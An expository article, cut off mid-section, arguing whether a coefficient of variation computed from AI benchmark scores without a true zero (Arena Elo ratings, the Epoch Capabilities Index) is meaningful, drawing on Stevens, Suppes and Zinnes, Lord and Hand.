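# Whether the coefficient of variation is meaningful for AI scores without a true zero

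## The coefficient of variation, scale types and the scores given to AI models

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of a set of numbers divided by their mean, usually written as a percentage. Because it measures spread relative to the mean, people can use it to compare the variability of things that differ in size or unit. Chemists use it to report how closely repeated runs of an assay agree, and engineers use it in quality control.

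A CV depends on where the scale's zero sits, because the mean is a distance from zero. Length and weight have a natural zero, but many AI scores have one that somebody chose. Chess-style ratings include a round number that the publisher added, and one capability index sets its scale using values that its makers assigned to two reference models. Measurement theorists and statisticians disagree about whether a CV from such scores describes the models or only the choice of zero.

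### Spread relative to size

For a standard deviation σ (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) and a mean μ,

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Lel'chuk, in *Coefficient of variation*, adds the condition that μ must be positive.

The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the coefficient of variation in an 1896 paper on heredity and evolution, to compare how much men and women vary. The men in his English data were taller than the women in a ratio of about 13 to 12. He reasoned that larger bodies have larger deviations, so it was "idle" to compare the raw spreads of the two sexes. He therefore divided each standard deviation by its own mean. By that measure, English husbands varied more in height than English wives, while among the German working classes the women varied more, at 4.26% against 4.02%. Pearson wrote that the coefficient "may be only a convenient mathematical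 expression", but he believed that it would turn out to be more.

His skull measurements show the effect of dividing by the mean. In a set of male skulls from an excavation by the archaeologist Flinders Petrie, length averaged 185.3 millimetres with a standard deviation of 5.78, and breadth averaged 135.0 with a standard deviation of 4.41. Length varies more in millimetres, but breadth varies more relative to its mean, with a CV of 3.26% against 3.12% for length. The CV for length is still 3.12% in centimetres (mean 18.53, standard deviation 0.578) and in inches (mean 7.294, standard deviation 0.2275), because a change of unit multiplies the standard deviation and the mean by the same number, which cancels when one is divided by the other.

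For temperatures, by contrast, the CV depends on the scale used. Three days at 10, 20 and 30 °C have a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C (dividing the summed squared deviations by n − 1, as is usual for a sample), so their CV is 50%. For the same days, the CV is 26.5% in Fahrenheit and 3.4% in kelvin. Converting from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to every reading, which raises the mean to 293.15 but leaves the standard deviation at 10. Three days at −10, 0 and 10 °C have a mean of zero in Celsius, so their CV is undefined on that scale, but in kelvin it is 3.7%.

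The Kelvin scale has a true zero, which stands for none of the quantity. The Celsius zero is the freezing point of water, chosen for convenience.

The CV is one of several measures of relative dispersion, which divide a measure of spread by a typical value. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an older textbook, allows the mean deviation or the quartile deviation as the numerator and the median as the denominator. It also mentions an alternative, measuring each deviation by its ratio to the geometric mean, but says this never came into general use.

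### Stevens' scale types

The skulls and the weather differ in scale type. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) set out the classification that people still learn. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation, using a loudness scale by Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, as its test case. Its 19 members ended no closer to agreement, mainly because they disagreed about what measurement is. Stevens proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

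An admissible transformation changes the numbers on a scale without losing any of the information they contain. Examples are multiplying by 2.54 to convert inches to centimetres, and multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The fewer admissible transformations a scale has, the more information its numbers contain.

| Scale type | Admissible transformation | What the numbers fix | Examples | Statistics that Stevens adds at this level |
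|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Numbers on football players | Number of cases, mode |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Equality of differences | Celsius, Fahrenheit, calendar dates | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | Equality of ratios | Length, weight, kelvin | Coefficient of variation |
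| Absolute | None except leaving x as it is | The number itself | Counts, probabilities | None beyond those for ratio scales |

The last row is a later addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Stevens went on to separate ratio scales that have a natural unit from those that do not, and the ones with a natural unit became known as "absolute". The column of statistics is cumulative, so any statistic that suits an ordinal scale also suits an interval or ratio scale. Stevens placed each statistic by requiring that it stay invariant under the transformations in its row. Statisticians have argued over this rule ever since, and Velleman and Wilkinson criticize it in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*.

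Stevens offered a test for a scale of unknown type. If the scale still serves all its purposes after a constant is added to every value, that is "proof positive" that it is not a ratio scale. If it also does so after the values are squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale either. If any two values can be swapped without harm, the scale is nominal. He thought psychologists had little need of a true zero, because people's intelligence, like everyday temperature, varies over a range that is small compared with its distance from any zero, and one can study it usefully without defining zero intelligence.

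In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) applied the four scale types to AI. Perrier classed sorting models by architecture as nominal, a leaderboard ranking as ordinal, and training time, energy use and parameter count as ratio measures. The interval example was a hypothetical capability score with an arbitrary zero.

### How models get their numbers

Accuracy is the simplest of the scores in use. It is the share of a test's items that a model gets right,

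$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{k}{n}$$

for k correct answers out of n. A model that solves 150 of 200 problems scores 75%. When the items are tasks to carry out instead of questions to answer, people call the same fraction a success rate. Benchmark authors, AI developers and independent testers all publish accuracies, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects them across the field. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, it records a rise from roughly 12% to 66.3%. The report also restates some results as percentages of a human baseline, so that a model at 105% does 5% better than people do.

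Accuracy takes no account of how confident a model was. Log-loss does. It applies when a model assigns probabilities to what might happen, and it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what did happen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

If a language model gives the next three words in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and the log-loss is their average, 0.768 nats. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1.107 bits. Lower is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every word that appeared would score 0. For events with only two outcomes, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, write each term as −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event occurred and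 0 if it did not. This is the same rule, because one half of the expression is always zero. AI developers and academic groups publish log-loss mostly in papers about training.

A standardised score places a result within a reference group. If the group has mean m and standard deviation s, a raw score x becomes

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

With a group mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, a model at 70% has a standardised score of 2. Within the reference group, the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 by construction. Some publishers then multiply the scores and add a constant to make them easier to read. IQ tests commonly use 100 + 15z, which would turn the model's 2 into 130. In AI, standardised scores come mainly from researchers who average several benchmarks and do not want the one with the widest spread to dominate. Stevens seems to have been unsure how to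 classify these scores. His 1959 table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists "Standard scores" in the interval row, followed by a question mark.

An Elo rating needs no answer key. It comes from contests, originally in chess, and its defining property is that the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. If A's rating exceeds B's by d points, the expected win rate of A is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

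Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The most quoted AI ratings come from Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena started in 2023 inside the research group LMSYS and later became a company. It still publishes the ratings and, as LMArena announced, the code that produces them.

Arena has changed how it calculates ratings. At launch, it adjusted them after each battle according to the difference between the expected and actual results. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch, after more than 130,000 votes, to the Bradley-Terry model, which gave more stable ratings. The model estimates each competitor's strength by minimising log-loss on the votes. Angelopoulos and colleagues then multiply the estimates by 400 and add 1,000 to bring them into the range familiar from chess, a step they call "purely cosmetic".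 (The 400 matches the formula above when the estimates are in base-10 logarithms.) Arena still changes details of the fitting. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it added a correction for voters' tendency to favour the model on the left in one new kind of battle.

Item response theory puts a test where Elo has an opponent. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams, and it treats ability as latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly and one has to infer it from results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale that the research group Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks and publishes:

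$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The link function is the assumed curve that turns the gap C − D into a score. The Elo formula has the same shape, with an opponent's rating in place of D and a slope of about 0.0058 per point.

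The slope strongly affects a model's expected score. Epoch AI compares the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

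The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the benchmark results don't determine where the scale starts. They don't determine the size of its unit either, because the slopes can compensate for any change in it. Epoch AI first fixes both by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. It then converts the fitted values linearly into the published scores, setting GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Those two scores have no uncertainty in the index, and the interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them.

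The time horizon replaces points with a duration. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time that a skilled person needs for the task. The evaluation group METR publishes it. The calculation fits a logistic curve to successes and failures against the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

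where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting t equal to h gives one half. The horizon at a stricter success rate is shorter: with β equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. A time horizon is therefore incomplete without its success rate.

### What people ask of the scores

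People who compare models often want to know how spread out they are on one measure, for instance whether the leading companies have drawn level. With Arena ratings, they can describe this spread in rating points or win rates. Stanford HAI lists the best rating for each of six companies in March 2026. Anthropic led with 1,503, just ahead of xAI with 1,495 and Google with 1,494. OpenAI followed with 1,481, then Alibaba with 1,449 and DeepSeek with 1,424. The top four are within 25 points of one another, whereas the top four a year earlier spanned roughly 97. By the Elo formula, Anthropic's model should beat OpenAI's in 53% of votes and DeepSeek's in 61%.

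The report also turns rating gaps into percentages of the ratings. It describes the 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) as 3.4%, and a 174-point gap in May 2023 as 15.2%. A CV likewise expresses the spread of a whole group of ratings as a percentage of their mean. The six ratings above have a mean of 1,474 and a standard deviation of 31, so their CV is 2.1%.

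People also ask whether models differ more on one benchmark than on another. Raw standard deviations can't answer this because the units differ. Stanford HAI notes that as little as 3 percentage points separate the top 15 models on tests of professional work, such as tax and legal reasoning. The six companies on Arena span 79 rating points. These two spreads can't be compared directly, nor can either be compared with a spread in hours for time horizons or in nats for log-loss. Dividing each spread by its own mean removes the units, as it did for Pearson's skull measurements.

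## The case that a coefficient of variation needs a true zero

The CV depends on where a scale's zero is, because moving the zero changes the mean but not the standard deviation. This did no harm for Pearson's skull measurements, since zero length is not a matter of choice. The publisher of an interval scale does choose the zero, and can change the CV by moving it without any model getting better or worse. On the strict view, a CV from such a scale partly reflects the publisher's choice, and nobody should present it as a finding about the models.

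### What moving the zero does

Take scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and re-express each score x as ax + b, with a greater than zero. The constant b raises every score and the mean by the same amount, so it has no effect on distances from the mean, and the new standard deviation is aσ. The new mean is aμ + b. The CV becomes

$$\mathrm{CV}' = \frac{a\sigma}{a\mu + b} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu + b/a}$$

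If b is zero, a cancels and the CV stays as it was. Any other b changes the denominator and leaves the numerator alone. Someone who wants the CV to equal a particular positive number k can set

$$b = a\left(\frac{\sigma}{k} - \mu\right)$$

The new mean is then aσ/k, which is always positive, so the method works for every k. If no score may be negative, the CV has a maximum, which it reaches when the zero is at the lowest score, but this maximum is usually high.

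Someone might give up the single figure and defend the comparison instead. If two groups of models sit on the same scale, surely one of them varies more for its size? But a shift can reverse that too. Let group A have mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, let group B have μ_B and σ_B, and add a constant c to every score in both groups. The two CVs are equal when

$$c^{*} = \frac{\sigma_A\mu_B - \sigma_B\mu_A}{\sigma_B - \sigma_A}$$

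Which group has the larger CV depends on whether c is below or above this value. Both means are positive at this value whenever the group with the higher mean also has the larger standard deviation. Pearson divided by the mean because larger bodies have larger deviations, so this is the situation in which people use a CV.

If the group with the higher mean has the smaller standard deviation, no shift that keeps both means positive can change which group has the smaller CV. But the standard deviations alone give the same order, so the CV isn't needed to rank the groups.

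### Why the strict view demands invariance

Stevens allowed both the mean and the standard deviation on interval scales but reserved their quotient, the CV, for ratio scales. He allowed the mean because an item located at the mean stays there under any change of the form ax + b. A model of average capability on one version of a scale is therefore average on every version. This makes the mean a good marker of position, but the CV depends on the mean's distance from zero, which an interval scale does not fix. For the same reason, Stevens called it "meaningless" to describe one calendar date or Celsius temperature as twice another, or as greater by any other proportion.

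Suppes and Zinnes gave a fuller justification in *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963), where they were impatient with rules taught without a reason. They split the theory of measurement into two problems. The first is to show that a relation among numbers, such as "greater than", has the same structure as a relation among things, such as "heavier than". The second is to find which other assignments of numbers would also have that structure, and the answer determines the scale type. They treat the second problem as a mathematical question, sometimes a hard one, on which the experimenter's preferences have no bearing.

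They then defined a numerical statement as meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes had already made this invariance a necessary condition for meaningfulness. The approach became known as the representational theory of measurement, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky later developed it at length in *Foundations of Measurement*.

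Two statements about the weather illustrate the definition. The first is that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's. This is true if the readings are 110 and 100 °F, but false in Celsius, where the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8 and the ratio is 1.15. The second is that the change from yesterday to today is 0.95 times the change from today to tomorrow. If the readings are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the changes are 19 and 20 degrees and the ratio is 0.95. In Celsius the changes are 10.6 and 11.1 degrees, and the ratio is still 0.95.

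One reply is to name the scale. "In Fahrenheit, the ratio is 1.10" is true, and "the CV on Epoch AI's published scale is 2.7%" could be too. Suppes and Zinnes accepted this, but said that such a statement is about the weather "relative to a completely arbitrary choice of units". They argued that if the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could distinguish Fahrenheit from Celsius, and that everyone recognises such an experiment would be absurd. This seems to me the best argument for the strict view.

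It also gives a practical test for AI scores, which is whether any benchmark result or vote could show that one zero point is right and another wrong.

The definition is less strict than it may sound, because it applies to whole statements rather than individual operations. Suppes and Zinnes showed that on an interval scale one cannot meaningfully say that two days' maximum temperatures add up to more than a third day's, but one can say that January's average maximum exceeds February's, even though averaging involves adding. Similarly, a comparison of two groups' standard deviations stays meaningful if both are divided by the same mean, which cancels, but not if each is divided by its own group's mean.

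Suppes and Zinnes asked only which other numbers would have served equally well, but some of their contemporaries wanted stricter rules. One proposal allowed only arithmetic that matches a known physical operation. Another allowed full arithmetic only where physical addition exists, as it does for weights in a pan. Language models can't be physically added, so under rules like these even an average capability score would be in doubt.

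### A comparison that reverses on Epoch AI's scale

The ECI is not a ratio scale by Stevens's test, because its fitting procedure does not fix a zero point. Epoch AI adapted the index's framework from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted capabilities for 179 models and difficulties for 38 benchmarks to 1,324 benchmark scores. Only the gap between capability and difficulty affects the predictions, so adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

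Ho and colleagues needed a zero point to compare fits, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. A model at zero on their scale should score 50% on WinoGrande. Such a model is far from having no capability, and a weaker one would get a negative number.

Their estimates for two groups of three models show how the choice of zero can affect the CV. The older group is GPT-4 at 1.60, Claude 2.0 at 1.40 and Claude 3 Opus at 1.67. Its mean is 1.557 and its standard deviation is 0.140, so its CV is 9.0%. The newer group is GPT-5 at 2.65, Grok 4 at 2.51 and Claude Opus 4 at 2.26. Its mean is 2.473 and its standard deviation is 0.198, so its CV is 8.0%, which means it varies less relative to its mean than the older group does.

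Now put the same six models on the published scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an estimate of 1.81 and an ECI of 130, while GPT-5 has 2.65 and 150. A straight line through those two points gives

$$\mathrm{ECI} \approx 23.8\,C + 86.9$$

The older models' scores become 125.0, 120.2 and 126.7, and the newer models' become 150.0, 146.7 and 140.7. The older group's CV is now 2.7% and the newer group's is 3.2%, so the newer group varies more.

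| Position of the zero | CV of GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus | CV of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 units above WinoGrande's difficulty (Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 30, GPT-5 = 50) | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| At WinoGrande's difficulty | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.68 units below it | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 3.65 units below it (Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150) | 2.7% | 3.2% |

Nobody publishes the scale in the top row, but Epoch AI could have. It has the same unit as the ECI and puts every model 100 points lower. The crossing is also plausible, since it lies 0.68 units below WinoGrande's difficulty, which is less than the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The recipe given earlier could give the older group any CV up to 89% without making any score negative.

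The conversion is only illustrative. Epoch AI has since refitted the index with a different statistical method, so the published scores of these models may not match the converted ones. Ho and colleagues also list two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the line above uses the one from June 2024. With the October 2024 release, at 1.97, the two CVs are 3.5% and 4.0%, and the order still reverses. A difference of one percentage point between groups of three models means little in itself. The example matters because the sign of the difference depends on where the zero is placed, and better data on the same models would not settle where it belongs.

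Epoch AI tells readers that "Absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves" and that the scale is arbitrary. It chose 130 and 150 to put the scores in a convenient range, and it may revisit those values as new models and benchmarks come in. It does defend comparing differences, saying that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. There is separate doubt about whether the units are equal in that sense. Ho and colleagues also acknowledged a limit of their raw scale, writing that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means.

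Perrier gave a hypothetical capability score as an example of an interval scale, and the ECI is a real score of that kind. Perrier also argued that scale types matter in practice because the powerful tools of reliability engineering and quantitative risk analysis require variables of a known scale type. Someone who applies these tools to a score of the wrong type can't rely on the result.

A rough estimate of where the true zero lies would be enough for many purposes. If the true zero is within e points of the published one, the CV must lie between σ/(μ + e) and σ/(μ − e), which is a narrow range when e is small. Suppes and Zinnes sketched a similar idea for scales that only approximate a standard type. To rank the two groups in the example above, one would only need to know whether zero capability is below or above about 71 on the ECI. The newer group would have the larger CV if it were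 below 71, and the older group would if it were above 71 but still below the models' scores.

The link function doesn't identify a true zero. A model with no ability should presumably score 0% on everything, but the logistic curve approaches 0% only as capability goes to minus infinity. Moving the zero down towards that point makes every group's CV approach 0. Elo ratings have the same problem, because a player with no chance of winning would have a rating of minus infinity. One can convert ratings to odds, which do have a true zero, but a CV of the odds is a different statistic from a CV of the ratings.

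The strict rule excludes less than one might expect, because much of what people want to know about capability is a ratio of differences. Ho and colleagues suggested thinking in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", and o1-mini is 0.53 of a jump above GPT-4 on both their raw scale and the converted one, the ECI. They also tested whether progress had sped up by comparing the slope of the capability trend before and after a break in 2024. The slopes were 0.352 and 0.689 units a year, a ratio of about 1.95, which no change of zero or unit can alter. Percentage growth in capability, however, depends on the choice of zero. At their overall rate of 0.55 units a year, GPT-5's score would grow by 21% in a year on the raw scale and by about 9% on the ECI.

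Spread can be treated the same way. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models lay within about 0.2 units of one another. Comparing that with the yearly rate of progress, they concluded that the leading companies were probably a few months apart. Dividing 0.2 by the yearly rate of 0.55 gives a little over four months. This works as a relative spread, and it needs no true zero because its denominator is a difference between capabilities.

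### Percentages of an Arena rating

Stanford HAI takes percentages of scores that have no true zero. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) states that the Elo gap between the first and tenth models on Arena's leaderboard fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year, and the gap between the top two from 4.9% to 0.7%. Scientific American repeated the first comparison, writing that the top model had scored "about 12% higher" than the tenth, and later only 5% higher. The 2026 edition of the report gives the best US model 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, and describes the 39-point lead as 2.7%.

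That 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464. Subtracting the 1,000 points that Arena's researchers added leaves the US model with 503 points and the Chinese model with 464, a lead of 8.4%. Voters would still prefer the US model about 56% of the time. The same subtraction changes the older figures more, raising the 174-point gap of May 2023 from the 15.2% that Stanford HAI gives to roughly 118%.

The CV of a group of ratings is open to the same objection. Subtracting 1,000 from the six leading companies' ratings of March 2026 leaves their standard deviation at 31.2 points but lowers the mean to 474, so the CV rises from 2.1% to 6.6%. Neither figure describes the companies better. The votes determine only the differences between ratings, so the lowered scale has no true zero either.

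Such percentages are also hard to compare over time, because ratings at the top of the leaderboard have risen as models have improved, which increases the denominator. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the votes at any rating level, but that lead is 9.1% of a rating of 1,100 and 6.7% of a rating of 1,500. A gap could even widen in points while shrinking as a percentage, from 39 points over a rating of 1,100 (3.5%) to 49 points over a rating of 1,454 (3.4%).

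The convergence of leading models in the 2025 edition also holds in points, so growth in the ratings alone does not explain the smaller percentage gap. The top ten models in its chart for January 2025 lie between about 1,300 and 1,380, where a gap of 5.4% is about 70 points. The earlier gap of 11.9% would also have been 70 points only if the tenth model's rating had been about 590, but leading models were already well above 1,000. If the tenth model was near 1,100, the earlier gap was about 130 points, and the top model's expected share of votes against the tenth would have fallen from about 68% to 60%.

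The companies' best ratings show the same pattern, although the CV exaggerates the change. The six highest in the 2025 edition's chart of selected companies are Google at 1,385, OpenAI at 1,366, DeepSeek at 1,362, xAI at 1,288, Anthropic at 1,284 and Meta at 1,269. Their standard deviation is 50.7 points, compared with 31.2 for the six leaders of March 2026, a fall of 38%. The CV fell by 45%, from 3.8% to 2.1%. If 1,000 points were subtracted from every rating, it would have fallen by 58%, from 15.6% to 6.6%. For these two sets of ratings, the fall in the standard deviation is 38% wherever the zero is placed, but the size of the fall in the CV depends on the zero.

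Comparisons between editions are rough even in points. For February 2025, the best US model is 23 points ahead of the best Chinese one in the earlier edition and 5 points ahead in the later one. The later edition uses ratings with "style control", Arena's adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers, which may explain the difference. In the later edition, OpenAI led Google by 205 points in early 2023, and Google led OpenAI by 13 in March 2026. The US lead over China has widened again, from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026, and so has the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, from 7 points in August 2024 to 49.

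## The case that scale type does not forbid a statistic

It is undisputed that a CV depends on where its scale places zero, but many statisticians reject the rule Stevens drew from such algebra, that a scale's type determines which statistics people may calculate. They regard a statistic as arithmetic on a list of numbers and judge it by whether it helps answer the question being asked. On this view, anyone may calculate the CV of a set of Elo ratings, provided they are clear about what the result describes.

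### Lord's football numbers

The most influential argument that scale type does not forbid a statistic is a comic story by Frederic Lord, who worked on test scores at the Educational Testing Service. The story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), is about the numbers that players wear on their shirts. A year earlier, in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) had defended test scores, and the usual statistics that people calculate from them, against a common charge that he called a "libel".

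Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, retell the story. A professor loves to calculate means and standard deviations of his students' grades, although the grades are only ordinal. He feels so guilty about breaking Stevens's rules that he retires early. The university gives him a vending machine and a hundred quadrillion two-digit cloth numbers to sell to its football teams. The numbers are used only to tell players apart, so they are nominal. He shuffles them and sells some to the sophomores, then some to the freshmen, who soon complain that their numbers are low and that the sophomores are laughing at them.

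The professor asks a statistician whether this could be chance. The statistician compares the freshmen's average with the average of the whole stock, using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often values can fall far from their mean whatever their distribution. He finds that an average this low is very unlikely to occur by chance. The professor objects that one cannot average football numbers. The statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from" and tells him to draw more samples from the machine. The professor draws a great many, and only two have an average as low as the freshmen's. Convinced that somebody tampered with the machine, he gives the freshmen new numbers and comes out of retirement.

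Lord's readers took this as a counterexample to Stevens, because a statistic he forbade had been used to answer a sensible question, and the extra draws had confirmed the answer.

### Scale type and the question asked

By 1993, some statistical software enforced Stevens's table. Users had to declare each variable's scale type and could run only the analyses that the table allowed for that type. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) objected mainly that a variable has no single scale type, because the type depends on what somebody wants to know and what else they know.

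Their example is a raffle at a reception for statisticians. The hosts handed out tickets at the door, numbered consecutively from 1, and the winning number was 126. One guest checked it against her own ticket, which treats the number as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats the same number as a count, with a true zero. Another guest, holding ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order of the numbers. If he had known how regularly people arrived, he could have used the 70-ticket gap to estimate how much later he should have come.

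The guest could estimate attendance only because she knew the numbering began at 1. If it had begun at 101, ticket 126 would have meant 26 people. So a new question can turn a label into a ratio-scale quantity, but the person asking it still needs to know where the zero is.

Velleman and Wilkinson also argued that analysts often don't know the scale type when they start. For example, the identification numbers of a chain's shops look like labels, but if the company numbered its shops in the order they opened, the numbers may be related to sales. An analyst who obeys a ban on correlating labels would miss any such relationship.

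Real measurements also fit the scale types only roughly. The statistician John Tukey considered an instrument whose calibration error depends on the size of the reading. Its readings are not strictly on an interval scale, because a one-unit difference represents a slightly different amount at each end of the scale. A strict reader of Stevens would have to treat them as ordinal, and so could not test whether two populations had the same variance. If the ECI's units are only approximately equal, the same strict rule would forbid its standard deviation as well as its CV.

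Analysts routinely take logarithms or square roots to make a distribution more symmetrical or a relationship straighter, but Stevens allowed such transformations only for nominal and ordinal scales, on which symmetry and straightness are supposed to mean nothing. Some statistics also do not fit into his table of scale types and permitted statistics. The scores 10, 20, 30, 70 and 95 have a mean of 45, which requires an interval scale, and a median of 30, which requires only order. Dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest gives a trimmed mean of 40. An analyst can move gradually from the mean to the median by trimming more scores, and no row of the table covers the steps in between.

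Velleman and Wilkinson concluded that banning statistics by scale type "does not work". Researchers had broken the rules for decades and obtained useful results. Stevens conceded in 1951 that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly, psychologists should not use means and standard deviations with them. But he allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because the results were often fruitful.

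That record is weaker support for the CV than for the mean. It comes largely from studies that treated ordinal scores as interval scores, which rarely mattered with typical data in the simulations that Velleman and Wilkinson cite. Stretching a scale usually leaves the higher-scoring group with the higher mean. Moving the zero distorts a CV more seriously. On Epoch AI's scale, it reversed which of two groups of models had the higher CV, even though the data were not unusual.

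### Two ideas of what measuring is

Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traced much of the dispute over scale type and statistics to a disagreement about what measurement is. In the representational theory, which Suppes and Zinnes helped to build, many sets of numbers can represent the same relations among things, so a conclusion should hold for all of them. In the operational theory, the measuring procedure defines the quantity and gives each object one number, so there are no equally good alternatives to check.

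Hand illustrated the difference with rocks hung one at a time from a spring. Someone assigns each rock a number, larger for rocks that stretch the spring further. A representationalist who uses the numbers only to record that order may say that one group of rocks has a higher median than another, but not a higher mean, because other numbers in the same order could reverse which group's mean is higher. An operationalist may compare the means, because on this view the numbers are what the procedure produces, and anyone who repeats it can check the comparison.

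The ECI fits the operational theory fairly well. Hand thought that when researchers infer a variable from a statistical model instead of observing it, the observed scores and the chosen model define that variable. Capability on the ECI would then be whatever Epoch AI's procedure yields with its two chosen anchor values, and a CV of 2.7% would be a fact about capability in that sense. But changing an anchor value would define a new quantity. Hand made the same point about transformations, which he counted as part of the measuring procedure, so the original and transformed scores may give different results without either result being wrong.

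In the printed discussion of Hand's paper, D. J. Bartholomew objected that the operational theory settles every question of social measurement "by fiat", and that many of the concepts involved seem more firmly rooted than that. Capability is arguably one of them, because people consult the ECI to learn what models can do, and few would accept that changing the two anchor values changes what it measures.

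Hand agreed only partly with Velleman and Wilkinson. He accepted that no scale is "best" in advance for an operational measurement, but he wanted scale type to remain a property of data that represent something. He wrote that comparing two sticks by order alone does not make length an ordinal scale. He also mentioned a classical theory, in which quantities have real ratios that scientists try to discover. Someone who holds that theory would say that capability has a true zero that nobody has found yet.

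### What a CV of published scores can do

On the permissive view, the CV can be computed for any AI scores whose mean is not zero. The view also supports the stronger claim that the CV correctly describes the published figures. For example, the six leading companies' Arena ratings of March 2026 have a standard deviation equal to 2.1% of their mean, which a reader can verify from the leaderboard.

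A description of published figures can be useful in the way that Lord's average was. Suppose a leaderboard lists the same models on two dates, with the same standard deviation but a different CV. The change in CV shows that somebody has moved the zero, much as the freshmen's average was evidence about the vending machine, although the mean alone would have shown this too.

The most ambitious claim is that a CV can track change over time if the scale's anchor never moves. Arena is a good test of this claim, and its anchor has moved. At its 2023 launch, every model entered with 1,000 points and each battle transferred points from one model to the other, which kept the average across all models at 1,000. With that anchor, an unchanged model loses points as stronger rivals arrive. Three models at 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100 have a CV of 4.8%. If newcomers push each of them down by 150 points, the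 CV rises to 5.6%, though the three would still beat one another as often as before.

The Bradley-Terry model needed a different convention, because votes determine only the gaps between ratings. LMSYS's leaderboard code from 2024 shifted all the ratings so that Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open-weight model, always scored 1,114. Mixtral came out in December 2023, months after the first leaderboard, so it cannot have been the original anchor.

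Pinning a single model stops the drift, but the votes still don't determine where zero goes. At the value LMSYS chose for Mixtral, a hypothetical model rated zero would win about one vote in 610 against it. If LMSYS had pinned Mixtral at 1,000, a model rated zero would win about one vote in 317.

The other models' scores can still shift when one model's score is pinned. Arena's style control changed the gaps between models, and its May 2026 correction for voters' preference for the model on the left could change them too. A series of CVs that spans such changes mixes the models' progress with revisions to the method.

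Even with a perfectly stable anchor, a rising mean would lower the CV of the leading models if the gaps between them stayed the same. The standard deviation is a better measure of whether those models have drawn level.

### The dispute over search-engine metrics

Information retrieval researchers who evaluate search engines have had a very similar argument, and one side has measured how much the answer matters. Their metrics turn a ranked page of results into a score. Reciprocal rank, for example, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, so it is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.33 for third. It is 0 if the page contains nothing relevant. Researchers average it over many queries to compare systems.

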